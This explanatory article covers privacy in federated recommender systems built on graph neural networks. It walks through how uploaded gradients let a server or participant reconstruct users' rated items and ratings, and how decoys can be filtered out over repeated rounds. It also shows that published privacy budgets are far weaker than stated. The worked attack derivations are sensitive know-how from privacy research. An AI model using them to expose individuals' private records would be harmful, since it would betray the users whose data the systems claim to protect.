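# Privacy leaks and attacks in federated recommender systems built on graph neural networks

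## How a federated graph recommender works and who could attack it

A recommender system predicts which films, products or songs a person will like from what they and others have liked before. Most services collect everyone's ratings and clicks on central computers and make the predictions there. A federated recommender leaves each person's records on their own phone or laptop, which trains a copy of the model and sends back only the changes to it. Since 2021 researchers have also built federated recommenders on graph neural networks, which use the links between people and items, and sometimes between friends. Federated training is meant to protect privacy, but the changes sent back depend on private records and may reveal something about them, and any participant can send false changes.

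### Ratings, embeddings and the dot product

The recommender's data form a table with one row per user and one column per item. In some services, a filled cell holds a rating, such as four stars out of five. In others, it records only that the user clicked, watched or bought the item. These interactions can be sensitive even without ratings. For example, a list of the health books someone bought reveals a lot about them. Nearly all cells are empty, and the recommender has to estimate the missing values.

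To do so, the model gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, an embedding. Nobody assigns a meaning to the numbers; training searches for values that reproduce the known ratings. The item embeddings, stacked one per row, form the embedding table. The predicted rating of user *u* for item *i* is the dot product of their embeddings, which means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up:

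r̂(u, i) = x(u) · y(i) = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_d y_d

Suppose a user, Ana, and film P both have the embedding (2, 0). Her predicted rating for P is 2×2 + 0×0 = 4 stars. For film R, whose embedding is (1, 1.5), the prediction is 2×1 + 0×1.5 = 2 stars. Real embeddings are usually longer, often a few dozen to a few hundred numbers.

### What the graph adds

The same table can be drawn as a user-item graph, in which users and items are nodes and each interaction is an edge. A social link, such as friendship or declared trust, is an edge between two users. A graph neural network recomputes each node's embedding from those of its neighbours. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Graph Machine Learning*, give the general form of one layer, lightly simplified here:

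h_i(new) = σ( W · [ h_i , Agg{ h_j : j is a neighbour of i } ] )

Agg is an operation such as taking the mean, W is a set of weights learned during training, and σ is a simple non-linear function.

In an invented example, Ana has rated films P and Q, and her friend Ben has rated Q and R. Ben's embedding and Q's are both (1, 2). The example leaves out W and σ, and the layer takes an equal average of Ana's own embedding, (2, 0), the mean of her two films' embeddings, (1.5, 1), and Ben's embedding. Ana's new embedding is (1.5, 1), which raises her predicted rating for R from 2 to 3. Without the friendship, the layer would average only the first two, giving (1.75, 0.5) and a prediction of 2.5, so half of the rise comes from the social link. Real systems weight these inputs unequally. FeSoG, a social recommender from 2021, learns separate weights for friends, items and the user's own embedding.

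Each additional layer reaches one step further into the graph. After two layers, Ana's embedding contains some information about R, which she has never rated, because it reaches her through Ben. If they were not friends, the path would run from Ana to Q to Ben to R and take three layers. In a federated system, Ana's device stores her own films and friends but not Ben's ratings, so these longer paths are missing. To compensate, designers add a neighbour exchange, a step that gives a client embeddings from outside its own graph.

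Designers add graph information because most users have rated very few items. *Federated Social Recommendation with Graph Neural Network* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) adds social links for users with few records, assuming that linked people share tastes. If a new user has three friends but no ratings, the model can average information from those three neighbours. *FedGNN* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence from centralised systems that graphs help. It compares methods by root mean square error, roughly the typical size of a wrong prediction. On a MovieLens set with about one million ratings, a standard method without a graph had an error of 0.883 and a graph-based one had an error of 0.832, a reduction of 6%. On Flixster, where users had rated far fewer items, the errors were 1.375 and 0.941, a reduction of 32%. The two methods differ in more than the graph, however.

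### One round of training

Federated recommendation began with a system that a Huawei team described in January 2019. *Federated Collaborative Filtering for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Recommendation System* (Ammad-ud-din, Ivannikova and colleagues, 2019) presented it as the first federated version of collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's tastes from those of many. The system did not use a graph, and later systems changed the model but kept much the same training cycle.

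At the start of a round, the server, which coordinates training, picks some of the clients, each of which is one user's device, and sends them the current shared model. This model includes item embeddings and, in a graph system, the weights of the neural network. In many designs, the user's own embedding never leaves the device.

Ana's device then trains the model locally. It predicts 4 stars for film P, but she gave it 5, so the squared error is (5 − 4)² = 1. The device computes the gradient, which is how the error would change if each number in the model went up slightly. For P's embedding (leaving the graph layer aside), the gradient is −2 × (5 − 4) × (2, 0) = (−4, 0). The minus sign means raising the first number would reduce the error.

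The client then uploads its gradients or, in other designs, the changed parameters. Either kind of upload is an update.

Finally, the server combines the updates, usually by averaging them with more weight on clients with more data, and moves the shared model a small step in the direction that lowers the error. If Ana's gradient were the only one and the step size were 0.05, P's embedding would become (2.2, 0) and her predicted rating 4.4. The next round starts from the new model. Fu and colleagues warn that researchers use "aggregation" both for combining client updates and for averaging over neighbours inside a graph network.

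In the 2019 system, the client's upload for item *i* had the form

f(u, i) = c(u, i) × ( p(u, i) − x(u) · y(i) ) × x(u)

where p is 1 if the user interacted with the item and 0 if not, and c is a confidence weight that is larger for observed interactions. The server needed only the sum of these terms over all users. Ammad-ud-din and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, on MovieLens and on a snapshot of viewing records from an in-house video service with 6,077 users. Accuracy was statistically similar to that of the centralised version. They called the design private because the server adds up the uploads without needing to know whose they are. That argument leaves open what a single upload gives away.

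### What reaches each participant

The server has access to more information than any other potential attacker. Without extra protection, it receives each client's update separately in each round, and it has the model the client started from. In some designs it also stores a table of user embeddings.

A client sees less, but still more than its own data. It gets the shared model in each round it joins, so it can compare successive versions to see what other users' updates changed. In a social recommender, it may also download other users' embeddings. FeSoG's clients, for example, download the complete user table.

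Some systems use a third party for the neighbour exchange. In FedGNN, a second server receives each user's embedding and encrypted item identifiers, finds users whose encrypted identifiers match, and passes their embeddings on as anonymous neighbours. Wu and colleagues assume that the two servers do not collude. They acknowledge that users' interaction histories would be exposed if the servers pooled the decryption key and the matched records.

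An outsider can become one or more clients by registering accounts. Each fake account receives the same information as a real one, and its owner can upload anything. The server cannot check an upload against the ratings supposedly used to compute it, because the system is designed to keep those ratings on the device.

Two variants have different participants. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (Mi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes peer-to-peer designs, in which clients exchange parameters directly with their neighbours instead of through a server. This removes the participant best placed to observe the others, but malicious updates spread more easily. In other systems the participants are companies, here called parties, each holding records on many people. *Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network for Recommender System* (2023) deals with this kind of system,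 where another concern is what one company could learn about another's customers.

### Curious and malicious attackers

An honest-but-curious participant follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. Liu and colleagues assume that both the server and the clients behave this way, sending correct information and not tampering with training. This assumption is convenient for a privacy analysis, but it excludes the fake accounts described in the previous paragraphs, so a defence designed under it may not help against them.

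A curious attacker may be after several things:

- interactions, meaning which items a user rated, bought or clicked. Deciding whether one particular item is on the list is membership inference; recovering the whole list is reconstruction, a word that also covers recovering the ratings;
- ratings, meaning how much the user liked those items;
- social links. Fu and colleagues point out that a graph's structure can leak directly, when someone shares the list of edges, or indirectly through the embeddings of its nodes;
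- personal attributes such as gender or age, which nobody entered into the recommender but which tastes may give away.

Protecting one of these does not protect the others. *A Survey on Federated Recommendation Systems* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of pseudo items, which are unrated items that a client adds to its update as decoys. The decoys can hide which items the user rated, but they leave the gradients of the rated items unchanged, and a server may still work out the ratings from those gradients.

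A malicious participant departs from the protocol, mainly through poisoning, in which clients send crafted updates to change what the shared model recommends. A seller might want one product shown to more people, while a competitor of the service might want its recommendations to get worse for everyone. The usual defense is robust aggregation, which discards or shrinks updates that look abnormal. Sun and colleagues note that false updates are harder to pick out in recommenders because honest users have very different tastes, so their updates also differ widely.

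### Noise, encryption and sums

Local differential privacy means that the client adds random noise before anything leaves the device. Let M be the randomised procedure that turns private data into an upload. M satisfies the definition with privacy budget ε if, for any two possible inputs x and x′ and any set S of outputs,

Pr[ M(x) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ M(x′) ∈ S ]

With ε = 1, no output is more than about 2.7 times as likely under one input as under another. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak. A common method clips each number to the range from −δ to δ and adds noise from a Laplace distribution of scale λ. Two clipped numbers differ by at most 2δ, so ε = 2δ/λ for each number. Under the basic accounting rule, the ε values add up over all the numbers a client sends and all the rounds it joins, so the total can be large even when ε per number is small.

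Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted numbers. In an additive scheme such as Paillier's, a server can combine the ciphertexts of 4 and 1 into a ciphertext of 5 without learning any of the three numbers. The predictions lose no accuracy to noise, but the computation is heavy, and the protection depends on who holds the secret key. In one design that Sun and colleagues review, the clients hold the key, and the protection fails if any of them passes it to the server.

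Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of many clients' updates. One method adds random masks that cancel in the sum. Say Ana's number is 4 and Ben's is 1, and their devices agree on a secret random number, 17. Ana's device sends 4 + 17 = 21 and Ben's sends 1 − 17 = −16. The server adds them and gets 5, the correct total, but neither message alone reveals the original number. Practical protocols must also handle devices that drop out halfway. The sum may still reveal private information if few clients contribute, and the server cannot easily apply robust aggregation because it cannot inspect individual updates.

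### Evidence from deployments and from simulations

No service is publicly known to train a graph recommender across its users' personal devices in production. The deployments that researchers have described each lack at least one of these elements.

The largest deployment is in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. *A Scalable Approach for Partially Local Federated Learning* (Singhal, 2021) reported that a federated model for suggesting GIFs and stickers, deployed to hundreds of millions of users, raised the click-through rate by 29.3%. The model kept user embeddings on the devices, but it used matrix factorisation, a plain dot-product model without a graph. *FederatedScope-GNN* (2022) describes a graph network in commercial use, trained jointly by three e-commerce departments with no personal devices involved. Joint training raised the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of ranking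 quality, from 0.6209 to 0.6278 on held-out logs. As recently as 2026, Slokom and Bellogin's *Beyond Centralization* presented a 53-day trial with 22 participants as among the first live deployments of a federated recommender in a study of this length. That system had no graph either.

Nearly everything known about attacks on these systems therefore comes from simulation. Researchers take a public dataset, treat each user in it as a client, and run the server and all the clients on their own machines. *Personalized Recommendation Models in Federated Settings* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven federated recommenders with graph networks, all tested on public data. The datasets that matter most here are MovieLens, which comes from a film-rating site and exists in several sizes; Ciao and Epinions, from shopping-review sites; and FilmTrust, from a film site. All but MovieLens record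 which users trust each other, and these trust links serve as the social links. The figures below come from Wu and colleagues for MovieLens and from Liu and colleagues for the rest; the last column is calculated from those figures.

| Dataset | Users | Items | Ratings | Social links | Ratings per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 943 | 1,682 | 100,000 | none | 106 |
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 3,706 | 1,000,209 | none | 166 |
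| Ciao | 7,317 | 104,975 | 283,320 | 111,781 | 39 |
| Epinions | 18,069 | 261,246 | 762,938 | 355,530 | 42 |
| FilmTrust | 874 | 1,957 | 18,662 | 1,853 | 21 |

Papers use different versions of the same dataset, so two results on "Epinions" may not be comparable. Sun and colleagues list 1,508 users for FilmTrust and 116,260 for Epinions.

The choice of data also limits what the results can show. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) finds that most studies of federated recommendation rely on MovieLens, which was not designed for the purpose. Its users have rated over a hundred films each on average, out of a catalogue of a few thousand, so they poorly represent the new users the graph was meant to help. Singhal writes that in large deployments most users never take part in training, and those who do probably take part only once. In a simulation, the same few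 thousand clients can take part in round after round, so an attack that compares two updates from the same person has far more opportunities than it would on a service of Gboard's size.

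## 2019–2020: uploaded gradients reveal items and ratings

The Huawei system of January 2019 sent each client's gradients to the server in readable form. Five months later, *Secure Federated Matrix Factorization* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed that a server could calculate a user's ratings from such gradients. It also pointed out a simpler leak, in which a client reveals which items its user has rated by uploading gradients only for those items. *Federated matrix factorization for privacy preserving recommender* calls these two concerns existence-privacy (whether a rating exists) and value-privacy (what the rating is). All of this early work concerns matrix factorisation, which uses no graph.

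### Reading the list of items

A client's training error depends only on the items its user has rated. If Ana has rated only films P and Q, changing the embedding of film S does not affect her error, so her gradient for S is a row of zeros. The rows for P and Q are nonzero unless the model predicts a rating perfectly. The server knows which row belongs to which film, so it can read Ana's complete list of interactions from a single upload without any calculation.

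Leaving out the zero rows still reveals which items the user rated, because only those items' rows are uploaded. Designers leave the zero rows out to save bandwidth. For an average MovieLens-1M user and embeddings of 64 four-byte numbers, the full table is about 950 kilobytes and the rated rows about 42. On Epinions, which has a much larger catalogue, the same calculation gives 67 megabytes and 11 kilobytes. Chai and colleagues implemented both kinds of upload and wrote that the full table leaks nothing, which is true of their system only because it encrypts the gradients, so the server cannot tell a zero from any other number.

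Small changes to the training procedure do not stop the leak. Many systems add a regularisation term, a penalty that keeps the embeddings small. If a client applies the penalty to the whole table, the gradient row for an unrated item is a fixed multiple of that item's current embedding, which the server can calculate and subtract. If a client uploads its updated table instead of gradients, the server can subtract the table it sent out and see which rows changed.

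Downloads can also reveal the list if a client requests only the rows it needs. In *FedGRec* (2022), a graph recommender, each client therefore requests a random mix of items its user has and has not interacted with. It then trains on pairs, learning to score the item the user interacted with above the other. In a plain dot-product model, this training gives the two items in a pair gradients that point in opposite directions, so a server that saw an individual update could still sort the requested items into two groups, one of which would be the user's history.

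The Huawei system is an exception to the zero-row rule because it treats every item without an interaction as a weak "no", which makes every row non-zero. The server can still work out which items the user interacted with. Each row is a multiple of the user's embedding x(u), and for an item without an interaction the multiple is −c × (x(u) · y(i)), with the same c for all such items. The server can take the direction of x(u) from any row, then divide each row's length along that direction by the dot product of the direction and y(i). The result is the same number for every item without an interaction, and the few items with a different number are the ones the user interacted with. This is a calculation from the published formula, not a tested attack.

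### From gradients to ratings

Knowing that someone rated a film is less than knowing that they hated it. To see how the ratings leak, let p be the user's private embedding, q_i the embedding of item i and r_i the rating. Leave out regularisation and the constant factor of −2, both of which the server can correct for. The uploaded row for item i is then

g_i = ( r_i − q_i · p ) × p

The bracket is a single number, the prediction error, so every row is the same private list p multiplied by a different number. The server immediately learns the direction of p, but not its length. A user with *n* ratings and a *d*-dimensional embedding has *n* + *d* unknown numbers, and the rows determine all but one of them.

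Suppose Carla's embedding is p = (1, 2). She has given 5 stars to an item with embedding q₁ = (1, 1) and 1 star to an item with embedding q₂ = (2, 0.5). The model predicts 3 stars for both, so the errors are 2 and −2, and her device uploads

g₁ = 2 × (1, 2) = (2, 4)

g₂ = −2 × (1, 2) = (−2, −4)

The server sees that p must be t × (1, 2) for some unknown scale t. The errors must then be 2/t and −2/t, and the predictions are both 3t. Adding error and prediction gives the ratings:

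r₁ = 2/t + 3t

r₂ = −2/t + 3t

If t were 0.8, the ratings would be 4.9 and −0.1, which are not possible star ratings. Only t = 1 gives whole stars from 1 to 5. Multiplying r₁ + r₂ = 6t by r₁ − r₂ = 4/t gives r₁² − r₂² = 24. Since r₂ is at least 1 and r₁ is at most 5, r₁ must be 5 and r₂ must be 1. Carla's ratings are at the two ends of the scale, so the scale's limits are enough to determine them. Had she given 4 and 2 stars, the same steps would give r₁² − r₂² = 12, which many pairs of fractional ratings satisfy but only one pair of whole-star ratings does.

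One upload is therefore enough here. A longer list of ratings makes the server's task easier, because a wrong value of t would have to turn every rating into a whole number by chance. This shortcut depends on the rating scale, but Chai and colleagues gave a more general method that uses a second upload.

Between the two uploads, Carla's device also updates her own embedding, and the server knows the rule it follows:

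p(new) = p + 2γ × ( sum of error × q_i over her rated items )

Here γ is the step size. With γ = 0.05, her new embedding is (1, 2) + 0.1 × (−2, 1) = (0.8, 2.1). The server can write the same step in terms of t, which gives (t − 0.2/t, 2t + 0.1/t). In the second upload, every row points along the new embedding, so the second number in each row is 2.1/0.8 = 2.625 times the first. Setting

( 2t + 0.1/t ) / ( t − 0.2/t ) = 2.625

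gives t² = 1. The solution t = −1 would make both ratings negative, so t = 1, and the ratings are again 5 and 1. Chai and colleagues reach the result by a longer route. They combine the two uploads and the update rule into one equation for a single entry of p and solve it numerically, for example with Newton's method.

Their 2019 update rule left out the step size and the regularisation of the user's embedding. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2020) added both in the journal version, and the argument still works. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) also included the penalty on item embeddings when they restated the attack in *Practical and Secure Federated Recommendation with Personalized Mask*.

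For the two-upload method, the server must be able to read the gradients, receive two consecutive updates from the same client, and know the step size. It must also assume that the client took exactly one training step between the updates and rated nothing new. The one-upload shortcut would be the greater danger on a service of Gboard's size, where a client may never send a second update.

### How many ratings the attack recovers

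Chai and colleagues proved the leak mathematically but did not measure it. In *PrivMVMF*, Mai and Pang (2022) ran the attack on MovieLens-1M with embeddings of six numbers. Their model also used each person's age group, gender, occupation and region, and clients uploaded gradients for these too. Mai and Pang rounded the server's estimates to the nearest whole number and counted how many were correct.

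| How the client computes its own embedding | Item rows uploaded | Uploads needed | Ratings correct | Attributes correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution each round | Rated items | 1 | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Exact solution each round | All items | 1 | 87.9% | 89.0% |
| Gradient steps | Rated items | 2 | 82.2% | 92.3% |
| Gradient steps | All items | 2 | 81.8% | 84.7% |

Solving for the user's embedding exactly is worse for privacy than updating it with gradient steps, because the exact solution is a known function of the ratings and attributes. The server has no unknown scale to find, so it needs only one upload. With gradient steps, the equations also determine the ratings in principle, so the lower score probably comes from the numerical solver, which does not always find the right solution.

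The rows for "all items" are harder to interpret. In that setting the server must also work out which items the user never rated, which Mai and Pang code as zero. Their users rated only about 4% of the films on average. If the accuracy covers every film, as their definitions suggest, a server that guessed "unrated" every time would be right about 96% of the time, more often than the attack. The attribute scores need similar caution, because the paper codes each attribute as a series of yes-or-no entries, most of which are "no". The 99% results are strong evidence that the algebra works in practice, but the scores between 80% and 90% for full-table uploads are much weaker evidence that the attack works on the items a user did rate.

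Mai and Pang also added random Laplace noise to the gradients. With a noise scale below 0.5, the attack stayed more than 30 percentage points above random guessing in all four settings. When clients sent only rated items, a noise scale of 2 brought the attack's accuracy on ratings close to random guessing.

### What another participant can recover

*Privacy Threats Against Federated Matrix Factorization* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2020) considers two participants who hold different users' ratings and average their item tables after each round. If one participant's entry was 2 and the average is 3, the other's entry must have been 4. Subtracting the starting value and dividing by the step size then gives the other participant's gradient.

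From there the attack resembles the server-side attack. Gao and colleagues assume that training has almost finished, so the victim's embedding barely changes from round to round, and they solve for it using gradients from several rounds. The attacker recovers the embedding and the ratings, but not the victim's name. Chai and colleagues' encryption does not prevent this attack, because every client holds the key and can decrypt the shared table.

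With thousands of clients, subtracting one's own contribution leaves the sum of many other users' contributions. This sum can still reveal individual users' changes because ratings are sparse. An average item on Epinions has about three ratings from 18,069 users. Suppose the server picks 100 clients at random for a round and one of them has rated such an item. The chance that another of the 100 has also rated it is about 1%, so the change to that item's row nearly always comes from one person. The changes to all the rows that only this person changed also point in the same direction, so an observer could group them. Changes to popular items combine contributions from many users and would be much harder to separate. Gao and colleagues ran no experiments, and the grouping step is a calculation that would need testing.

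### What changes in a graph network

Non-zero rows also leak items in recommenders built on graph neural networks. In FedGNN, as Wu and colleagues describe it, the client's graph consists of the user, the items the user has interacted with and some neighbouring users. The client uploads gradients for both the embeddings and the network. An item outside the graph does not affect the client's error, so its row in the embedding gradient is zero unless the client deliberately fills it in.

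Graph systems still use this kind of upload. In *Federated Learning and Unlearning for Recommendation with Personalized Data Sharing* (2026), clients keep their user embeddings private and send the server their updated item tables. Users can share some interactions openly, and their devices train only on the rest. Without further protection, the changed rows would therefore identify exactly the interactions a user had decided not to share. The server also weights each table by the number of interactions left on the device, so its operator knows how many items to look for.

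The calculation of ratings is less straightforward. In a graph network, the user's final embedding, here h, is computed from the embeddings of neighbours, including the rated items. An item's embedding now affects the error in two ways: through the prediction for that item, and through h, which enters every prediction. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Lossless and Privacy-Preserving Graph Convolution Network for Federated Item Recommendation*, give a formula for an item's gradient with these two parts. For a simple layer that gives each rated item the same fixed weight *a*, it becomes

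g_i = e_i × h + a × ( e₁q₁ + e₂q₂ + … )

where e_i is the prediction error for item i. The first part points along h, as before. The second part generally points somewhere else, so the rows no longer lie along one line and Chai and colleagues' derivation fails at its first step.

In this simple case, however, a server can repair it. Suppose Carla's final embedding is h = (1, 2) and is half her own base embedding and half the mean of her two items, so that *a* = 1/4. Her items, ratings and errors are the same as before. The second part of each row is then 1/4 × (−2, 1) = (−0.5, 0.25), and her device uploads

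g₁ = (2, 4) + (−0.5, 0.25) = (1.5, 4.25)

g₂ = (−2, −4) + (−0.5, 0.25) = (−2.5, −3.75)

The two rows point in different directions, but the second part is identical in both, so the server can remove it by subtracting one row from the other. This leaves g₁ − g₂ = (4, 8), which again lies along (1, 2). The remaining unknowns are the scale of h and one of the errors, and the two numbers in g₁ supply two equations, which have two solutions. One gives a first rating of about −12, which is outside the rating scale, and the other gives the true ratings, 5 and 1. The server needs only one upload and doesn't have to assume that ratings are whole stars. Averaging over neighbours therefore doesn't protect the ratings by itself, at least when the weights are fixed and equal and the client takes one training step. This result also comes from a calculation, not a published attack.

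Many graph recommenders, including FeSoG, instead use attention, where the network calculates each neighbour's weight. An item's weight then depends on its own embedding and on the user's private one, so changing the item's embedding also changes the weights of the other neighbours. Each row gains further terms that differ from item to item, so subtracting rows no longer removes them. Non-linear functions between layers have a similar effect. The server still knows the network's weights and could search for ratings that reproduce the gradients it received, but it has no short formula for the ratings.

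Gradients can leak user embeddings in matrix factorisation, but Wu, Pan and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that this leak had "not yet been discovered" in graph-based recommenders. They still protected the gradients in their own system. Their remark covers only the attacks known at the time and doesn't rule out the leak, and the example with fixed weights suggests that at least the simplest graph models leak embeddings this way.

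## 2021: FedGNN hides items among decoys and adds noise

In February 2021, Wu and colleagues described FedGNN, which trains a graph neural network across users' devices and tries to prevent both leaks found in matrix factorisation. Each client mixes the real rows of its upload with rows for pseudo items to hide which items the user has rated. It also adds random noise to every number it sends, to hide the ratings themselves. A revised version, FedPerGNN, appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2022, and several later systems copied parts of the design.

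Wu and colleagues chose decoys because encryption hides the list of items only if each client uploads a row for every item in the catalogue. FedGNN's embeddings have 256 numbers each, so at four bytes per number, a full table would take 3.8 megabytes for MovieLens-1M and 267 megabytes for Epinions, and encryption would make it larger. With 1,000 decoys, an average user's item rows take about 1.2 megabytes on MovieLens-1M and 1.1 megabytes on Epinions.

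### How a client disguises its update

A FedGNN client trains a graph attention layer on its local graph, then changes the resulting gradients in three ways before uploading them.

The client first adds the pseudo items by picking M random items that its user has not rated and making up a gradient row for each. It draws these rows from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real rows. The covariance describes how the numbers in a row vary together, so the decoys resemble the real rows in pattern as well as size.

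In the earlier example, Carla's two real rows without a graph were (2, 4) and (−2, −4). Their mean is (0, 0), and in both rows the second number is twice the first. Every decoy drawn from the matching distribution also has a second number twice its first, for example (1.4, 2.8), so its direction doesn't distinguish it from the real rows.

The rating that the row implies might expose the decoy. If this decoy belongs to a film with embedding (1, 0.5), the model predicts 2 stars. The row equals 1.4 × (1, 2), where (1, 2) is Carla's embedding, so it implies a rating of 2 + 1.4 = 3.4 stars. Carla can only give whole stars, so her real rows all imply whole-star ratings. With enough real rows, a server could find the scale of her embedding and discard most of the decoys. This calculation assumes a model without a graph and an upload without noise, but it suggests that the decoys need the noise to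 work.

Next, the client clips every number to the range from −δ to δ and adds Laplace noise of scale λ to each, including those in the decoy rows. Wu and colleagues set δ = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.28, nearly three times the largest possible clipped value. The model can still learn because the server averages the uploads of 128 clients in each round, which reduces the noise on the shared network weights about elevenfold.

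Wu and colleagues also argue that gradients contain much less private information than the raw data, citing the data processing inequality. The theorem guarantees only that gradients cannot contain more information than the data they came from. The 2019 attack showed that they can contain all of a user's ratings.

### The neighbour exchange

In FedGNN's neighbour exchange, a second server matches users by their encrypted item identifiers and passes on their embeddings. The clients encrypt the identifiers with a public key that the recommendation server creates and sends out.

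FedGNN trains for three epochs, or passes over the users, and leaves the neighbours out for the first two because the user embeddings are still inaccurate. It then runs the exchange once. The client links the new neighbours to its user but not to the items they share. Wu and colleagues chose this to limit what a malicious participant could learn. A later section covers what the exchanged embeddings reveal about the graph.

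The matching step needs encryption that always turns the same identifier into the same ciphertext. Wu and colleagues specified homomorphic encryption, but common homomorphic schemes such as Paillier's add randomness, so two encryptions of one identifier would differ. The 2022 version uses RSA, which produces matching ciphertexts if the client adds no random padding.

### Accuracy and the 2022 revision

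Wu and colleagues tested FedGNN on six public datasets and averaged ten runs on each. The table below gives root mean square errors in rating units. It includes only the better of the two methods without a graph, which are the 2019 Huawei system and Chai and colleagues' encrypted matrix factorisation.

| Dataset | Best centralised method | FedGNN | Best federated method without a graph |
|---|---|---|---|
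| MovieLens-100K | 0.905 | 0.920 | 0.948 |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.832 | 0.848 | 0.872 |
| MovieLens-10M | 0.777 | 0.803 | 0.841 |
| Flixster | 0.941 | 0.989 | 1.059 |
| Douban | 0.732 | 0.790 | 0.817 |

FedGNN came between the other two on all five datasets and on the sixth, YahooMusic, which uses a scale of 1 to 100. On MovieLens-1M, its error was 1.9% higher than that of the best centralised method.

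The defences reduced accuracy somewhat. The error was lowest with no decoys. It rose when clients added some, then fell as the number grew, because the random gradients of many decoys partly cancel when the server averages them. Wu and colleagues chose 1,000 decoys as a compromise between accuracy and the amount of communication. Clipping gradients at 0.1 instead of 0.2 made little difference, but clipping at 0.05 raised the error substantially. They measured accuracy and communication but did not test the defences by attacking the system.

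The 2022 version changed several details that matter for privacy:

| | FedGNN (2021) | FedPerGNN (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | largest absolute value (L∞ norm) | sum of absolute values (L1 norm) |
| Stated privacy budget with δ = 0.1, λ = 0.2 | 2δ/λ = 1 | 2δ/λ for each epoch, 3 in total |
| Second server | need not be trusted | trusted |
| Anonymous neighbours | linked only to the user | linked to the items they share with the user |
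| Neighbour exchange | once | repeated, with three rounds giving the lowest error |
| After training | no upload described | clients upload their final user embeddings |

The last change gives the recommendation server an embedding for every user. Because the server also holds the item embeddings, it can predict how each user would rate any item. It needs these predictions to provide the service, but they also reveal each user's estimated tastes, no matter how well the noise and decoys protected users during training.

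FedPerGNN's errors were 4.0% to 9.6% lower than those of encrypted matrix factorisation. The team acknowledged that trusting the second server not to collude was a strong assumption, and that the system might be vulnerable to many malicious clients.

### What a privacy budget of 1 covers

The guarantee of local differential privacy has to hold for everything a client sends. For Laplace noise, the budget is

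ε = Δ / λ

where Δ is the most that two possible uploads can differ before noise, adding the absolute differences over all their numbers. For a single clipped number this gives 2δ/λ = 1, the value that Wu and colleagues report for FedGNN.

A row has 256 numbers, each of which can change by 0.2, so for one row Δ is 51.2 and ε is 256. An average MovieLens-1M user uploads about 166 real rows and 1,000 decoys, or 298,496 numbers, so the basic bound gives an ε of about 298,000 for one round alone. This figure is calculated from FedGNN's published settings and leaves out the network's weights, which would increase it. A budget that large puts no meaningful limit on what the upload reveals. Reducing ε to 1 with the same clipping would require raising λ from 0.2 to about 60,000, and the noise would then be far larger than the gradients.

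The budget grows because an observer can combine many noisy numbers. Suppose the server knows that, before noise is added, every number in a certain row is 0.1 if Carla liked the film and −0.1 if she disliked it, and that the two are equally likely. If it guesses from the sign of one noisy number, it is right about 70% of the time. If it adds up all 256 numbers, the total without noise is either 25.6 or −25.6, while the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only about 4.5, so the guess is almost never wrong.

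That example is the worst case. If the numbers were 0.01 and −0.01, guessing from the sum would be right only about 71% of the time. Real gradients vary within a row, and the server may not know which patterns to look for. The calculation therefore shows that FedGNN lacks the guarantee stated in its paper, but it doesn't show that an attack would succeed. A later section covers experiments that attack noisy updates directly.

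### Choosing the wrong norm

The privacy budget ε depends heavily on which norm the client uses to clip its gradient. For a gradient with entries 0.3 and −0.4, the L∞ norm (the largest absolute value) is 0.4, the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) is 0.5, and the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) is 0.7. The privacy guarantee of Laplace noise requires a limit on the L1 norm. Limiting either of the other norms also limits the L1 norm, but much more loosely when the upload contains many numbers. The table below gives ε for each norm at δ = 0.1 and λ = 0.2.

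| What the client limits to 0.1 | One number | One row of 256 | Upload of 298,496 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ norm, as in FedGNN | 1 | 256 | 298,496 |
| L2 norm | 1 | 16 | 546 |
| L1 norm, as in FedPerGNN | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*RAIFLE* (Pham, Kulkarni and Houmansadr, 2025) points out two similar mistakes in FPDGD, a federated system that learns to rank search results. FPDGD limits the L2 norm of the model weights although it adds Laplace noise. The noise also meets only the central form of differential privacy, in which users trust someone else to collect and protect their updates.

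The L2 error also occurs in *No prejudice! Fair Federated Graph Neural Networks for Personalized Recommendation* (Agrawal, Sirohi and colleagues, 2023). Its graph recommender builds on FedPerGNN and is meant to be equally accurate for different groups, such as men and women. Clients limit the L2 norm to δ and add Laplace noise, but the paper gives 2δ/λ as the upper limit on the privacy budget. For *n* numbers, the basic bound is √n times that.

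FedPerGNN corrects the formula by switching to the L1 norm, but this makes its reported accuracy hard to explain. If a client clips the whole upload at once, and the upload is as large as FedGNN's, the absolute values of its 298,496 numbers add up to at most 0.1. The noise on each number is then more than 800,000 times the numbers' average size, and averaging over 128 clients reduces it only about elevenfold. A model could hardly learn from such uploads. The software may therefore clip smaller pieces separately, in which case the privacy budgets of the pieces would have to be added up.

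None of the three norms covers which rows a client sends. The client adds noise to the values in a row, but the upload must still identify the item for each row. If a client always sends all its real rows, only a user who has not rated film R can produce an upload without a row for R. No finite ε allows an upload to rule out a rating with certainty. A FedGNN user therefore relies entirely on the decoys to hide which items they have rated.

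### Decoys over repeated rounds

Within a single upload, the decoys work roughly as intended. Wu and colleagues measure the protection decoys provide by the ratio of all uploaded items to real ones, which is about 7 on MovieLens-1M. A server that picked an item at random from an average user's upload would have about a one-in-seven chance of picking one the user had rated.

With several uploads from the same client, the server can compare them. A rated item appears every time, while a freshly drawn decoy usually doesn't. MovieLens-1M has 3,706 items, so an average user has left about 3,540 of them unrated. The chance that a given unrated item is among the 1,000 decoys is 1,000 / 3,540, or about 0.28. The chance that it is among them three times in a row is 0.28³, or about 0.02, which leaves about 80 unrated items alongside the 166 real ones. In general, with U unrated items and M decoys,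 the number left after *n* uploads is on average

U × (M / U)ⁿ

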